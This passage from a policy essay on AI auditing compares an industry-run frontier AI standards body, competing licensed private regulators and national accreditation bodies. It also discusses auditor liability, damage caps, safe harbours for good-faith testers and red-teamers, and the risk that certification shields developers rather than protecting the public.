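The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that an AI body would need independent audits of whether companies met its standards and a clear plan for moving from voluntary to mandatory rules. Without that plan, developers could keep the body voluntary for as long as it suited them.

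The version developers are now planning has less protection than the one Hassabis proposed. In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). They had first wanted federal supervision, but an executive order to arrange it stalled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

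*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for tests before release, for incident reports and for certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are undecided. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the companies were considering METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as possible scientific advisers. The companies had not yet contacted some of the candidates. If Barnes took the role while still leading METR, she would advise the body that decides whether METR and its rivals qualify as auditors.

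Three developers with the power to certify auditors could do more harm than one developer choosing its own. An auditor that published a damaging report on OpenAI might lose its certificate and then be unable to audit Google and Anthropic. The certifying authority should at least have to give public reasons for withdrawing a certificate and let the auditor appeal to people the companies did not appoint. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects more broadly that executives and officials are settling such questions in private, without any political accountability.

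### Private regulators that compete

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would set detailed rules and check that the company followed them. The government would monitor the results and revoke the licence of any regulator that missed its targets. California's IVOs are partly based on this design, but developers there do not have to hire one.

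Competition between regulators could produce better methods than a government would devise alone. One regulator might require an embedded team, and another might use automated monitoring that costs less and catches more. For self-driving cars, the government could compare injuries per million miles under each regulator and close the worst one.

Companies would choose their own regulator, which could encourage leniency. Chile's car inspectors became more lenient when drivers gained a choice. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to punish regulators that compete by being lenient, but this requires outcomes the government can measure, and catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the government allows each developer a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, but a lenient regulator lets its six clients run a 1 percent chance each, ten times the limit. After five years, there would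 still be a 74 percent chance that none of them had caused a disaster and that the regulator looked successful.

Regulatory markets therefore seem better suited to common harms, such as biased hiring tools or faulty customer-service agents. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to inspect regulators' methods directly, which would require much of the expertise that the system was meant to supply.

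### Accreditation by national bodies

Most countries already have organisations that accredit laboratories and certifiers. EU law requires each member state to choose a single national accreditation body, which may not operate for profit or compete with other countries' bodies. Britain's national accreditation body is UKAS, a nonprofit company. The United States has several private accreditors, so a certifier there can look for a lenient one.

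An accreditor reviews a certifier's staff, procedures and independence, watches some of its work, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. Accreditors from other countries review the accreditor, which helps expose any favouritism towards local firms. Extending this system to AI would be quicker than creating a new institution. But accreditors often depend on fees from the organisations they accredit, and they usually publish much less about individual faults than the PCAOB does.

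Procedural checks can miss fraud, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French company PIP secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that certified PIP's quality system, announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. The EU later required unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years. An AI accreditor could similarly require auditors to make some unannounced checks, such as asking to see a model's logs the same day.

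### When should an auditor have to pay?

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so injured women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, but a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. People harmed by a badly audited AI model could face the same uncertainty about whether courts would hold the auditor liable.

Courts have long worried about making auditors liable to everyone who relies on them. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for negligence in auditing the borrower's accounts. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." The lender could still sue for fraud. Later courts have disagreed about how far a careless auditor's duty extends.

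If only the developer can sue, an auditor has little legal reason to protect the public, because the developer will rarely complain about a report that was too favourable. But unlimited liability could drive away the auditors best able to pay damages. If a $600,000 audit carries a 0.1 percent chance of $1 billion in damages, a large accounting firm would face an average loss of $1 million, more than its fee, and would sensibly refuse. The start-up in the earlier example, with only $20 million to lose, would face an average loss of $20,000 and might accept, so the riskiest developers could end up with the auditors least able to pay damages.

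Brundage and colleagues share the concern that auditors may avoid the highest-risk systems, where an independent check is most valuable. They also point out that a developer could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price.

A cap on damages would help if every auditor also had to carry insurance up to the cap. Germany limits an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence at a listed company to €16 million, with no limit for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A similar cap would let a large firm estimate its risk, and the insurance requirement would stop a start-up from undercutting it by working uninsured. The developer should stay liable for damages above the cap, since it built the model and earns far more from it than the auditor does.

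### Safe harbours and their conditions

A safe harbour protects someone from legal claims if they follow certain rules. Brundage and colleagues propose one for good-faith auditors and researchers. To qualify, they would have to test under disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information, and break no other laws. A court could later examine whether they met these conditions.

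The protection would also stop developers from suspending testers' accounts. A company's automated filters may be unable to distinguish someone testing whether a chatbot will help design malware from a criminal. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed something similar in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Developers could adopt much of this now by publishing rules for testers and promising not to retaliate against those who follow them.

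A safe harbour for testing should not excuse a careless audit. Unlike a researcher who reports a flaw in a public chatbot, an auditor who tells the public that a developer's safeguards are adequate has promised that the system is safe. The auditor should be liable if it did not do the work needed to support that promise.

### Could an audit protect the company instead of the public?

Some proposals would also protect developers that submit to audits. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen under a law like the early version of California's SB 813, which would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

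Suppose a certified model helps criminals shut down a group of hospitals, causing $500 million in damage. If the certificate protects the developer from liability and a cap limits the auditor's liability to $20 million, the hospitals and their patients bear at least $480 million of the loss. If the auditor also has a full safe harbour, the hospitals and patients bear all of it.

Supporters of legal shields argue that developers need a reward for accepting audits that the law does not require. Brundage and colleagues take no firm position, but they consider the case for a shield strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that the best safeguards could not have prevented. They warn that giving developers a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

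A safer rule would let courts treat an audit as evidence of care, as California's final law does, and give deeper audits more weight. The developer would lose that benefit if it had misled the auditor or ignored a serious finding. Miranda Bogen of CDT told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations also need a clear division of responsibilities and a way to tell the relevant outsiders when a model fails a safety check. If the hospitals' insurers had known of a failed check, for example, they could have insisted on a different model before the attack.
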